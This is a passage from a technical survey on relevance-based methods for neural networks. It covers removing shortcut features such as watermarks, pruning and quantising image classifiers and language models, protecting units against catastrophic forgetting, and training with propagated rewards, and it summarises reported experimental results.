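Projecting every image lowered accuracy on clean images by between 16 and 34 points. EfficientNet was damaged even more than its accuracy indicates. Its F1 score, which is low for a classifier that ignores rare classes, fell from 82.0 to 8.5, so the model was probably assigning nearly every image to the most common class. One cause of the damage was that the reflection direction also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis.

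The conditions prevented most of this harm, but they also left some artefacts in place. In VGG16, projecting every image raised accuracy on images with reflections by 37 points, while projecting only those the detector flagged raised it by less than 8. The class condition was the best compromise in ResNet18. It also suits the watermark channel, since it could suppress the watermark direction when the model predicts "safe" or "whistle" but not when it predicts "puma".

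*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a milder edit called SpuFix, which replaces positive activations along a shortcut direction with zero and keeps negative ones, so the direction can no longer support the class but can still count against it. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts the directions so that those for different concepts are closer to perpendicular. Projecting out the unadjusted direction for a timestamp significantly reduced accuracy on clean images, while projecting out the adjusted direction reduced it less.

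Choosing a smaller unit can have a similar benefit. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) tested repairs of CLIP on photographs of birds in front of unusual backgrounds. Removing background-related directions within attention heads improved overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-performing group. It also worked better than an earlier method that removes whole heads. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) changes only one connection weight and does not need images labelled by whether they contain the shortcut.

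### Subtracting the shortcut's relevance

A correction can also leave the activations alone and adjust the logit. After identifying the watermark subspace for "carton", Chormai and colleagues subtracted its relevance from the carton logit. The subspace also contained some valid evidence, so they subtracted only the amount above the average for training images of cartons:

$$f_{\text{refined}}(x) = f(x) - \max\big(0,\; R_k(x) - \mathbb{E}[R_k]\big)$$

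If the average is 2 and a new image has a relevance of 7, the carton logit falls by 5. An image with a relevance of 1 keeps its original logit.

The test used cartons and four classes that VGG-16 often confuses with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Adding Chinese watermarks to a quarter of the non-carton images reduced accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The correction recovered 3.6 percentage points, mainly because the model mistook fewer of the other objects for cartons. So a watermark that is not decisive for recognising one photograph of a safe can still cause errors on other images.

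Retraining the network's last layer on images with added watermarks recovered slightly more, 4.8 points, but someone has to create those images and decide how many to include. This is difficult if the shortcut is an object in the scene instead of overlaid text. DRSA needs neither artificial images nor labels for the shortcut, but a person has to recognise the subspace, and every corrected prediction needs an extra backward pass. The method also treats the subspace's share of the logit as the effect of removing the watermark, and the two can differ in a deep network.

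### Penalising sensitivity and pruning unused units

Right Reason ClArC, which Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe and test, trains the network further with a penalty on its sensitivity to the shortcut. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \Big( \nabla_a \big[m^\top f(a)\big] \cdot v \Big)^2 ,$$

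where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $f(a)$ is the list of logits and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is zero when a small step along $v$ doesn't change the weighted sum of the logits. Setting a class's entry in $m$ to zero exempts that class, so the whiskers of a puma could still count. Its developers found that this usually suppressed shortcuts better than either of the original ClArC methods.

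The penalty depends on a slope, which can be zero even when the shortcut has an effect, as in the earlier example of a capped output. Removing the shortcut from real images is therefore a safer way to check the result than measuring the penalty.

All these repairs require someone to have found the shortcut, but pruning whatever the network leaves unused on a set of clean images does not. Chormai and colleagues suggest extending their method to find irrelevant subspaces, partly because removing these could protect a network against unknown shortcuts. If a unit is inactive on every clean image, setting it to zero cannot change the answers for those images, but it can reduce accuracy on other images that contain a rare but valid feature missing from the clean set. Pruning also cannot remove a shortcut that shares its units with valid features. For example, if the clean set includes pumas, pruning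 would keep channel 361, including its response to the watermark.

### When the shortcut survives

A repair can lower the relevance of a shortcut without fixing the classifier. Bareeva and colleagues trained classifiers of cartoon birds to give the wrong answer whenever a green box appeared. In VGG16, projection reduced the box's share of relevance from 22.7% to 11.8%, but accuracy fell from 27.3% to zero on images with the box and from 98.8% to 59.9% on clean images. In ResNet18, projecting only when a detector found the box raised accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 97.0% and lowered it by about one point on clean images. Whether this repair works can therefore depend on the architecture.

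Sometimes a repair removes the wrong feature. Some ImageNet photographs of stoles, a kind of shawl, have rounded corners, but all of these show the same person in the same blue stole, so they could not be used to separate the two features. When Anders and colleagues projected out the "rounded corners" direction in a late layer, the relevance of the blue stole fell and that of the corners rose. Projecting in an earlier layer removed the corners correctly.

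A network that classified faces by gender used shirt collars as evidence for "male". Projecting out the direction for collars reduced their relevance on men but not reliably on women, whom the shortcut could harm. For one woman, the collar's relevance increased. The direction came only from photographs of men, because few women in the data wore collars, and it also seemed to include visible ears. The projection corrected a larger share of the network's wrong answers than the share of right answers it spoiled. Overall accuracy still fell, because 94% of the answers had been right before the change.

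Further training can bring back a shortcut that a projection removed. Delzer and Bender explain that the layers below the projection have to stay frozen, because otherwise they can learn to represent the shortcut along a different direction. Bareeva and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a network to rely less on one shortcut made it rely more on others that nobody had labelled. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), further training reduced reliance on an artificial pattern only marginally and widened the gap between accuracy with and without the pattern. Projection narrowed the gap but reduced accuracy on clean images to "unacceptable levels". The paper's own method, which uses attribution to guide its edits, brought the two accuracies close together with a small set of cleaned images.

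### A 2026 comparison with little data

Delzer and Bender compared projection, the sensitivity penalty and three other repairs on ResNet-18 networks trained on five data sets, including tissue samples and faces. For four of the data sets, they used only 800 training and 200 validation images and made the shortcut agree with the label in up to 98% of the images in a class. The smallest group, such as smiling people without the watermark that usually accompanied a smile, had only 8 training images.

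Methods based on explanations generally did better than two standard methods, retraining the last layer on balanced data and concentrating training on the worst-performing group. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped to develop. It alters each image just enough to change the network's answer, then has a person or an unbiased model check whether the true class has changed. If only the watermark has changed, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. It needs a good image generator and a reliable checker, but not a direction in a hidden layer or labels for the shortcut.

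The other four repairs require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested them with true labels and with labels from SpRAy, which worked poorly when the shortcut was complex or the smallest group was tiny. Gender in photographs of faces, for example, involves many features and produces no clear clusters. Even with true labels, the smallest group had only two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. That is too coarse to choose a layer or a penalty strength reliably, or to tell whether the repair worked.

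## Deciding which units to prune

Pruning can remove a shortcut, but people more often prune a network to shrink it or reduce the computation it needs. Someone who only needs to tell cats from dogs could do without many of the units in a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The simplest method, weight magnitude pruning, removes the units with the smallest weights. But as Mozer and Smolensky recognised in the 1980s, the size of a unit's weights is a poor guide to its effect on the output. Relevance is an obvious alternative because it measures what a unit contributed on real inputs. Pruning by relevance has usually worked better than pruning by weight magnitude, though the pruning procedure has often mattered more than the score.

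### Removing the least relevant channels

Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, proposed this procedure:

1. Choose a few reference images of each class that the pruned network should recognise.
2. For each image, start LRP with a relevance of 1 at the true class and propagate it back through the network.
3. Add up each channel's relevance over all positions and all reference images.
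4. Remove the channels with the lowest totals, 5% of the original number at a time.
5. If there is enough data, train the network further to recover its accuracy (fine-tuning). Then return to step 2.

Starting the relevance at 1 instead of the logit gives every reference image the same weight, even if the network is unsure about some of them. Yeom and colleagues merged batch normalisation into the convolutions and used the positive-only rule in every layer, so no channel had a negative score.

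Conservation also makes it possible to rank the channels of all layers together. Each layer's relevances sum to 1 per image, so the average channel has a relevance of 1/64 in a layer of 64 channels and 1/512 in a layer of 512. The ranking therefore tends to spare narrow layers, where losing a few channels could block the signal. The other criteria that Yeom and colleagues tested needed a separate normalisation step. Without it, pruning sometimes disconnected the output from the input.

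### A test on small networks

Yeom and colleagues first tested the scores on three artificial data sets of points in a plane. Each network had three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, and they removed 1,000 of the 3,000 neurons at once, without fine-tuning. They repeated this 50 times with different reference samples. They compared the scores with weight magnitude, the gradient and a first-order Taylor expansion, which estimates how much the training loss would change if a unit were removed.

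With one reference sample per class, pruning by weight magnitude preserved training accuracy best. With five or more, LRP did best on all three data sets. On new, very noisy points, LRP did best on two data sets and weight magnitude on the third.

LRP and weight magnitude selected very different neurons to prune. The first 250 neurons that each method would remove overlapped by 0.2%, 3.3% and 9.8% on the three data sets, while two random selections of 250 from 3,000 would overlap by about 8%. A network may therefore work without any one of several different sets of neurons, and selection by one method is weak evidence that a neuron does nothing.

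LRP was also the most consistent of the criteria that use reference samples. With ten samples per class, about 93% of LRP's 250 highest-ranked neurons stayed the same when the samples changed, compared with about 50% for the Taylor criterion.

### Image classifiers and the price in computation

The main experiments used networks trained on ImageNet and adapted to smaller data sets. The table shows results for Scene 15, a data set with 15 kinds of scene, after 55% of the filters were removed, with fine-tuning after each round of pruning. Computation is measured in billions of multiply-and-add operations per image.

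| Criterion | ResNet-50, accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, computation | VGG-16, accuracy (%) | VGG-16, computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 88.3 | 4.12 | 88.6 | 15.50 |
| Weight magnitude | 80.2 | 3.22 | 82.1 | 8.03 |
| Taylor expansion | 80.3 | 2.45 | 83.0 | 4.66 |
| Gradient | 78.7 | 2.42 | 82.7 | 4.81 |
| LRP | 85.4 | 3.01 | 84.0 | 6.94 |

LRP led by five points on ResNet-50 but by only one on VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten classes, removing 30% of VGG-16's filters gave an accuracy between 93.1% and 93.4% with all four criteria, compared with 91.0% for the unpruned network. Yeom and colleagues suggest that such gains come from removing filters for ImageNet classes that the new data set lacks. Fine-tuning can repair a poor choice of filters, which may explain why the four criteria gave similar results.

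The networks pruned by LRP also needed more computation than those pruned by gradient, 24% more for ResNet-50 and 44% more for VGG-16. LRP removed filters mainly from the upper layers, whereas the gradient and Taylor criteria removed more from the lower ones. Lower layers apply each filter at many more positions. In VGG-16, a filter in the second convolutional layer needs 32 times as many multiplications as one in the last. Comparing networks with equal numbers of filters therefore favours LRP somewhat, and its advantage might be smaller at equal computation.

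Someone who mainly wants speed could divide each filter's relevance by the computation that filter requires before ranking the filters. Running time also depends on the hardware, so Heidorn, Sabih and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware-Aware Evolutionary Explainable Filter Pruning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, search for pruning configurations that suit a particular device.

LRP's advantage was largest without fine-tuning. Yeom and colleagues randomly chose three ImageNet classes, took ten images of each and pruned the network for those classes alone, repeating this 20 times. At the pruning rates where the criteria differed most, LRP's accuracy exceeded weight magnitude's by 48 points on ResNet-18, 30 on ResNet-50 and 27 on VGG-16. With ten images each of cats and dogs, accuracy on that task stayed close to 100% as they removed more filters. In two of the 20 runs, however, VGG-16's accuracy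 dropped at a pruning rate of 50–55% and then recovered, and they could not find out why.

### Relevance-guided quantisation

Quantisation compresses a network by storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so quantisation rounds each weight to one of them, and small weights often become zero. When that happens, quantisation also prunes by magnitude, with the same weakness. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.5, a weight of 0.2 becomes zero, even if its input is 50 and it adds 10 to the neuron's sum. A weight of 1.1 becomes 1, even if its input is 0.1 and it adds only 0.11.

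*ECQx* (Becking, Dreyer and colleagues, 2021) used LRP to account for each weight's contribution when quantising a network. According to *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (Shukla and Tapas, 2026), this approach can preserve accuracy better than magnitude-based methods. Shukla and Tapas also describe a later framework that uses relevance both to prune a network and to give its parts different precision, making networks much smaller with no loss of accuracy.

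### Choosing the propagation rule

Yeom and colleagues left open whether another LRP rule would prune better. In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) divided each network into four groups of layers, tried different rules in each group and chose the combination that kept accuracy highest over pruning rates from 0% to 95%. They again used three ImageNet classes, ten reference images per class and no fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of units they could remove while keeping 95% of the original accuracy, with an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points.

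| Units | LRP tuned for pruning | LRP tuned for heatmaps | Rule of Yeom and colleagues | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 channels | 26 | 23 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| ResNet-18 channels | 41 | 40 | 18 | 20 | 5 |
| ResNet-50 channels | 45 | 45 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| Vision transformer neurons | 57 | 51 | 48 | 33 | 26 |
| Vision transformer heads | 66 | 51 | 44 | 39 | 47 |

The positive-only rule did far worse than the tuned rules on ResNets and no better than chance on attention heads. The best results came from computing both positive and negative relevance and first removing the units whose relevance was closest to zero. A unit with strongly negative relevance for one class may stop the network from choosing that class by mistake, so removing it can do as much harm as removing a supporting unit.

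Part of the tuned rules' advantage may come from the search itself, since Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues tuned them on ImageNet's validation images. But simply using the epsilon rule in all layers reached 64% on attention heads without any search, and it was also among the best choices for convolutional layers. The epsilon rule's heatmaps are often noisy, but the researchers suggest that this noise affects hidden layers less, partly because summing a channel's relevance over positions averages some of it out.

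With a small $\epsilon$, the epsilon rule gives roughly the gradient times the activation. The Taylor criterion that did poorly in the earlier tests also multiplies a gradient by an activation, but it uses the gradient of the training loss. That gradient is nearly zero for images the network classifies confidently, which may be why starting from the network's output works better.

These pruning rates apply to a network that has to recognise only three classes. When the networks had to recognise all 1,000 classes, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 could lose only a few per cent of their parameters before accuracy fell noticeably, while the vision transformer could lose about 20% of its heads or neurons. In convolutional networks, relevance-based pruning is therefore mainly useful for specialising a general network.

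### When pruning destroys a class

An average accuracy can hide the loss of a whole class. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An Accuracy-Aware Extension to LRP-Based Pruning for CNNs*, pruned networks for two random ImageNet classes and found that once the accuracy for one class began to fall, it collapsed, until the network gave the same answer for every image. They attribute this to a cascade in which pruning weakens the signal for one class, so less relevance flows back from its output. The channels that support that class then score lower and are pruned next.

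The explanation fits best when relevance propagation starts from the logit, which shrinks as the signal weakens. Starting from 1 instead, with a rule that conserves relevance, should prevent this effect, though pruning can still harm a class for other reasons.

Their remedy is to check accuracy after every step, using the harmonic mean of the class accuracies $A_c$ over the set of classes $C$:

$$A = \frac{|C|}{\sum_{c \in C} 1/A_c}$$

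The harmonic mean of the two accuracies is 0.9 if both are 0.9, and 0.89 if one is 1 and the other 0.8. It is defined as 0 if either accuracy is 0. When the mean falls, the program undoes the step and removes half as many channels instead. Once the step size is down to one channel, the program tries removing up to ten of the least relevant channels, one at a time, and prunes the one whose removal leaves the mean highest.

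The next table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against pruning rate, averaged over five runs with 30 reference images per class. Higher values are better.

| Network | Weight magnitude | LRP, scored once | LRP, rescored every round | LRP with accuracy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.429 | 0.719 | 0.749 | 0.864 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.439 | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.362 | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.870 |

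On VGG-16, the checks raised the area for the worse of the two classes from 0.493 to 0.792 in one run and from 0.395 to 0.826 in another. The methods ranked in the same order on chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia. Rescoring the channels after each round helped on VGG-16 but not on the ResNets.

Adding the same checks to pruning by weight magnitude raised its area on VGG-16 from 0.429 to 0.812, which is higher than LRP without checks and not far below LRP with them. Relevance still helped, but checking the accuracy mattered more than the choice of score. The checks require extra computation only during pruning, and the amount grows with the number of reference images.

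Pruning can also remove channels that matter for a rare class if that class is rare among the reference images too. Suppose 95 of 100 images show harmless moles and 5 show melanomas. A channel with a relevance of 0.2 for every melanoma and 0 for every mole averages 0.01. A channel with 0.02 for every mole and 0 for every melanoma averages 0.019, so the melanoma channel is pruned first. With equal numbers of mole and melanoma images, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.01, and the mole channel would be pruned first.

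Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, protect individual classes with a statistical test. They cut a neuron's outgoing connections, measure the change in the true class's probability on 128 images per class, and test each class separately at the 5% level. They keep the neuron if the change is significant for at least one class and cutting it lowers the probability on average. Otherwise they remove it immediately, so that every later test runs on the network as already pruned. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, in per cent, on ten classes:

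| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.0 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Weight magnitude | 26.0 | 24.0 | 40.1 |
| LRP | 65.6 | 18.2 | 36.9 |
| Conductance | 61.5 | 22.4 | 48.1 |
| Internal influence | 55.2 | 29.1 | 49.3 |
| C-SWAP's effect score, all neurons ranked at the start | 49.5 | 42.3 | 38.5 |
| C-SWAP | 72.1 | 80.3 | 68.1 |

LRP did well on ResNet-18 but worse than random on ResNet-50, in contrast to the earlier studies. One likely reason is that Bauvin and colleagues removed channels instead of setting them to zero. A skip connection adds the channels of one layer to those of another, so removing one channel also requires removing the channels it is added to, which may be important. When all neurons were ranked at the start, C-SWAP's own score did no better than LRP on ResNet-18. Again, most of the gain came from testing and removing neurons in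 turn.

C-SWAP is less suitable when there are many classes. If the tests were independent, a neuron with no effect would have a 40% chance of a significant result for at least one of ten classes. With 1,000 classes, such a result would be almost certain, so C-SWAP would keep many useless neurons. It also has to test every neuron separately, whereas LRP scores them all in one backward pass per image.

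### Detectors and language models

Weight magnitude is still a strong criterion in some settings. Shukla and Tapas removed whole layers from object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. They scored each layer by the absolute value of gradient times activation and removed the lowest-scoring 5% without fine-tuning. They report better trade-offs between accuracy and speed than with weight magnitude, but magnitude gave higher accuracy on four of the five detectors. For Faster R-CNN, accuracy was 0.155 with magnitude, 0.148 with their method and 0.152 without pruning.

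The speed figures are weak evidence for either score. Shukla and Tapas set the weights to zero but left the layers in place, so the number of operations stayed the same. The measured speeds still changed by −14% to +115%.

For language models, a stronger comparison is Wanda, a standard method that multiplies each weight's magnitude by the typical activation of its input. In the quantisation example, Wanda would keep the weight of 0.2 with the large input. Unlike LRP, it doesn't consider whether later layers use the result. Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, removed half of the weights in the linear layers of three language models without fine-tuning. These are the average accuracies on a range of tasks, in per cent:

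| Method | TinyLlama | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 48.7 | 59.7 | 63.9 |
| Weight magnitude | 41.4 | 51.3 | 38.8 |
| Wanda | 45.5 | 55.9 | 57.1 |
| LRP | 44.7 | 54.7 | 55.2 |

Wanda and LRP both pruned much better than weight magnitude did. Wanda did slightly better than LRP, although it needs no backward pass, but LRP did better than Wanda with more reference text. For general compression, the extra work of computing relevance therefore brings little or no benefit unless reference data are plentiful.

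LRP did better than Wanda when the aim was to isolate one ability. It found smaller sets of weights that preserved the performance of the 125-million-parameter OPT model on the name-choosing task described earlier. This makes sense because LRP starts from a particular answer, while Wanda gives a weight the same score regardless of which output it contributes to.

The researchers also reduced unwanted behaviour by subtracting each unit's relevance for toxic responses from its relevance for ordinary text and pruning the units with the lowest scores. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the chosen layers, made OPT's responses less toxic on average without worsening its predictions of ordinary text. Removing about 7,000 weights made it repeat itself less. The researchers show the change in toxicity on the same 93 prompts they used to choose the neurons, so the effect may be smaller on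 new prompts.

*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses ablation instead. It masks each attention head, measures how much performance drops on a small set of reasoning problems, and uses the result to decide which weights to remove. Testing each head directly is more practical than testing each weight, because a model has far fewer heads.

### Whether a pruned network is easier to understand

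*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether a network with fewer connections is easier to explain. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of a vision transformer's weights, mostly with Wanda, and trained it further. The next step was to find a circuit, the smallest set of hidden units that could reproduce the network's decisions about one class with every other unit held at its average activation.

The pruned networks' connections divided more cleanly into separate groups, but their circuits did not contain a smaller share of the units. Averaged over 100 classes, a circuit contained 15.0% of the units in the original network and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the pruned ones. The pruned circuits had about three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the networks.

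Even without pruning, further training enlarged the circuits slightly and made individual neurons less specific to a class, so studies of this kind need an unpruned network with the same extra training as a control. Zhang removed individual weights and did not select them by relevance. Removing whole channels leaves fewer units to inspect, but no one has tested whether it also makes each decision depend on fewer units.

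The circuits did help to explain which classes pruning harms. After one round of pruning to 70% without further training, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring the removed weights inside that class's original circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring circuit weights in this way undid 93% of the damage, measured by the fall in each class's log-probability, while restoring as many weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Classes with larger circuits also tended to lose more accuracy, so someone pruning a classifier could use circuit size as a warning sign, in addition to checking each class's accuracy.

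The pruned networks were also more fragile. Replacing a random 10% of the units' activations with averages left the original network with 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned networks with about half, and the 90%-pruned ones with 1–2%. Ablation in a heavily pruned network can therefore make almost any group of units look essential, even if the original network did not need it.

Which units survive pruning also depends on the procedure. In *Pruning as a Lens*, Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the vision transformer DINOv2 to work with only 24 attention heads, which were selected during training. When they trained the larger model to classify images, every run kept 20 of the same 24 heads. When they trained it to imitate the original model, the runs had only two heads in common. A surviving head is therefore not necessarily one that the original network relied on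 most.

Tan (2024), in *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, removed only the least important neurons and found that the explanations from most popular methods changed dramatically while the predictions barely did. The methods may be unstable, or the pruned network may reach its answers differently. In their 2024 experiments on tuned rules, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues found a closer link between explanations and predictions in a vision transformer pruned to recognise corgis. The change in its heatmaps correlated at 0.99 with its loss of confidence, and with well-chosen rules the background disappeared from the heatmaps before the dog did.

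Pruning a network for a single image can make that image's explanation clearer. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) removes the neurons that contribute least to one prediction, then computes the gradient of the remaining network. This gave better heatmaps than the gradient of the full network. But every image needs its own pruned network, so the method doesn't make the classifier itself any simpler.

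## Using relevance in training and in choosing an architecture

Pruning usually starts from a trained network, but relevance can also guide the training itself. It can be used to protect the units that an earlier task depends on or to set how much each weight changes. There is much less evidence that hidden-layer relevance helps people choose how many layers or channels a classifier should have.

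### Freezing the units an earlier task needs

A network that learns one task and then trains on another often gets much worse at the first, because the new training overwrites weights that the first task needs. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old data into the new training can prevent it, but the old data may no longer be available. Ede, Baghdadlian and colleagues (2022), in *Explain to Not Forget*, protect the relevant units instead:

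1. Train the network on the first task.
2. Rank the hidden units by their relevance for a small sample of images from that task, as in pruning.
3. Switch off the least relevant units until accuracy has fallen by a set amount, usually 2%.
4. Freeze the units that are still on by setting their learning rate to zero. A low learning rate would slow their changes instead.
5. Switch the other units back on and train them on the next task.

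In the experiments, each task had its own output layer, and the network was always told which task an image belonged to. The tasks therefore competed only for hidden units. The baseline was ordinary further training without protection.

The table shows the accuracy of VGG-16 in per cent. The first two experiments divide a set of face photographs, labelled with eight age groups, into two tasks.

| Tasks | Method | First task, before the second | First task, after the second | Second task | Final mean |
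|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, then older age groups | Baseline | 64.4 | 18.7 | 58.2 | 38.4 |
| | Freezing | 62.5 | 62.9 | 50.0 | 56.5 |
| Alternate age groups | Baseline | 68.3 | 52.7 | 80.4 | 66.6 |
| | Freezing | 70.9 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 73.0 |
| ImageNet, then all age groups | Baseline | 71.5 | 51.5 | 51.0 | 51.3 |
| | Freezing | 71.5 | 69.1 | 44.7 | 56.9 |

Freezing prevented most of the forgetting but lowered accuracy on the second task by 5 to 8 points. Preserving performance on ImageNet also required freezing about 73% of the units, even though Ede and colleagues allowed a 5% loss of accuracy in that experiment.

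Results varied with longer sequences of tasks. Mean accuracy rose by about 35 points over the baseline on six groups of 100 ImageNet classes, and by more than 40 points on CIFAR-10 followed by ten random groups of classes from the similar CIFAR-100 data set. When the groups contained related classes, such as vehicles or insects, the gain was almost 30 points. Ede and colleagues suggest that the network learns more varied features from random groups, which it can reuse for later tasks even when few units are free. The method failed on ten versions of a handwritten digit data set, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Mean accuracy fell from 77% to 75%, and fewer than 10% of the units were free after two tasks.

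These experiments show that freezing works, but not that relevance is the best way to choose what to freeze. Freezing every hidden unit would preserve the first task perfectly, since each task has its own output layer, so the difficulty is leaving enough units free for the next task. Ede and colleagues did not try freezing the same number of random units, or the most active ones, or test other methods of preventing forgetting. They also used test images to select the units, which may have made the accuracies slightly too high.

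### Training with a propagated reward

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which computes the slope of a loss (a measure of error) with respect to each weight and changes the weight slightly to reduce the loss. *Efficient and Flexible Neural Network Training Through Layer-wise Feedback Propagation* (Weber, Berend and colleagues, 2023) replaces the slope with a reward that LRP divides among the network's connections.

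Layer-wise feedback propagation (LFP) starts by giving each output neuron a reward. The reward is positive if the output should move further in its present direction, and negative if it should move back. For classifiers, Weber and colleagues use

$$r_c = o_c\,(y_c - p_c),$$

where $o_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $p_c$ its probability, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. LRP's basic rule then passes the reward down through the layers, in the same way as it passes relevance. If neuron $j$ receives a reward of $r_j$, the weight from neuron $i$ changes by

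$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, \frac{|w_{ij}|\, a_i}{z_j}\, r_j ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice, a tiny constant keeps the denominator away from zero, as in the epsilon rule. One update takes a forward and a backward pass, like gradient descent.

Like LRP's basic rule, LFP is closely related to the gradient in a ReLU network. Weber and colleagues prove that, without the tiny constant, this reward gives

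$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\, |w_{ij}|\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}},$$

where $L$ is the usual classification loss. This is gradient descent with each step multiplied by the size of the weight. Suppose two weights are 2 and 0.1, the slope of the loss is −1 for both and the learning rate is 0.1. Gradient descent changes the weights to 2.1 and 0.2, while LFP changes them to 2.2 and 0.11. Large weights can change quickly, small ones change slowly, and a weight of exactly zero never changes.

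LFP therefore produces sparser networks, with a few large weights and many close to zero. In most of the experiments, these networks kept their accuracy longer during pruning, whether Weber and colleagues removed weights by magnitude or by relevance. Because of the equivalence, LFP's success on ReLU networks is evidence for this way of scaling the gradient, but not for any extra information in relevance.

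The next table gives test accuracy in per cent for ReLU networks:

| Network | Images | LFP | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Birds | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| VGG-16 | Skin lesions | 86.5 | 87.1 |
| VGG-16 | Food | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Birds | 66.7 | 70.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Skin lesions | 85.1 | 86.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Food | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Smaller VGG | CIFAR-10 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| Smaller VGG | CIFAR-100 | 49.0 | 52.0 |

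LFP was usually slightly worse than gradient descent. Weber and colleagues also note that these networks had already learned to classify ImageNet by gradient descent, so the table is better evidence about adapting a network than about training one from scratch. The gap was sometimes much wider with other activation functions, for which the equivalence does not hold. With tanh, an S-shaped function, LFP reached 20.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 51.1% for gradient descent.

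### Networks without a usable gradient

The main reason to use LFP is that it doesn't need a gradient. For example, a step function outputs 1 if a neuron's sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so gradient descent provides no information about how to change the weights below it. LFP needs only the activations and sums, and can pass a reward through any active neuron.

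The first attempt to use this advantage failed. After training with LFP, ordinary networks with step functions were only 10% accurate on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which is no better than chance. Weber and colleagues found that many neurons became inactive early in training. An inactive neuron passes no reward to the layers below, so those layers stop learning. Adding a little noise to the activations during training greatly improved accuracy on handwritten digits, but training took 300 to 400 passes through the data.

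LFP worked better on spiking neural networks, whose neurons send pulses over time and which can run on specialised low-energy hardware. People usually train these networks by replacing the step function with a smooth one during the backward pass. On handwritten digits, LFP's best accuracy was slightly lower than this standard method's. On CIFAR-10, after the first few passes through the data, LFP was more accurate for both networks tested, and training took about as long.

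The reward doesn't need a gradient either. Weber and colleagues tried a penalty of fixed size for every wrong class that scored above the correct one. A small network learned to separate artificial groups of points this way, but training was unstable and depended heavily on the learning rate. LFP does require activation functions that never reverse the sign of their input. This excludes the sigmoid, which turns negative sums into positive activations.

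### Choosing the width of a text filter

Arras and colleagues compared three versions of their newsgroup classifier, with filters covering one, two or three consecutive words. They used relevance to measure each network's "explanatory power". For each post, they multiplied every number in a word's representation by its relevance and added the results over all words:

$$d_i = \sum_t R_{i,t}\, x_{i,t}$$

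Here $x_{i,t}$ is the $i$th number representing the word at position $t$. The 300 values of $d_i$ summarise what in the post was relevant to the network's output. A separate classifier then predicted each post's topic from the posts with the most similar summaries, and its accuracy measured explanatory power.

| Filter width | Number of filters | Accuracy (%) | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
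| 1 word | 600 | 79.79 | 0.8045 |
| 2 words | 800 | 80.19 | 0.8076 |
| 3 words | 600 | 79.75 | 0.8034 |

These scores are not a good basis for choosing a filter width, because they differ by about one standard deviation or less and the two-word network also had more filters. The word-deletion test described earlier was more informative. Deleting the most relevant words reduced accuracy faster for widths two and three than for width one, and the curves for two and three were similar. Arras and colleagues call the evidence weak, but it suggests that the wider filters respond to combinations of words and that two words are enough for this task.

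Relevance was more useful for comparing different types of classifier. A linear classifier based on word counts reached 80.10% accuracy, almost the same as the best network, but it gave high relevance to words such as "the" and "is". It also used the names "henry" and "pat" as evidence for the space topic, because they occurred mostly in space posts in the training data. The most relevant words for the network were nearly all related to the topic. This difference is a good reason to prefer the network, and comparing accuracies alone would not reveal it. But all these comparisons used the relevance of input words, not of hidden units.

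### Choosing depth and width from hidden units

Ten years after Arras and colleagues proposed using hidden-layer relevance to design classifiers, studies that choose depth, width or layer type this way still seem to be rare. One of the closest examples is *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which translates a trained network into logical rules. It scores each hidden unit by multiplying the number of times the unit appears in the rules' conclusions by the number of times it appears in their conditions. In one network with 128 hidden units, a few units had most of the total score. The researchers then tried a version with ten units, which had the second-highest accuracy of their five designs. However, the scores count appearances in rules instead of dividing up the network's output. The researchers also could have tried ten units without the scores.

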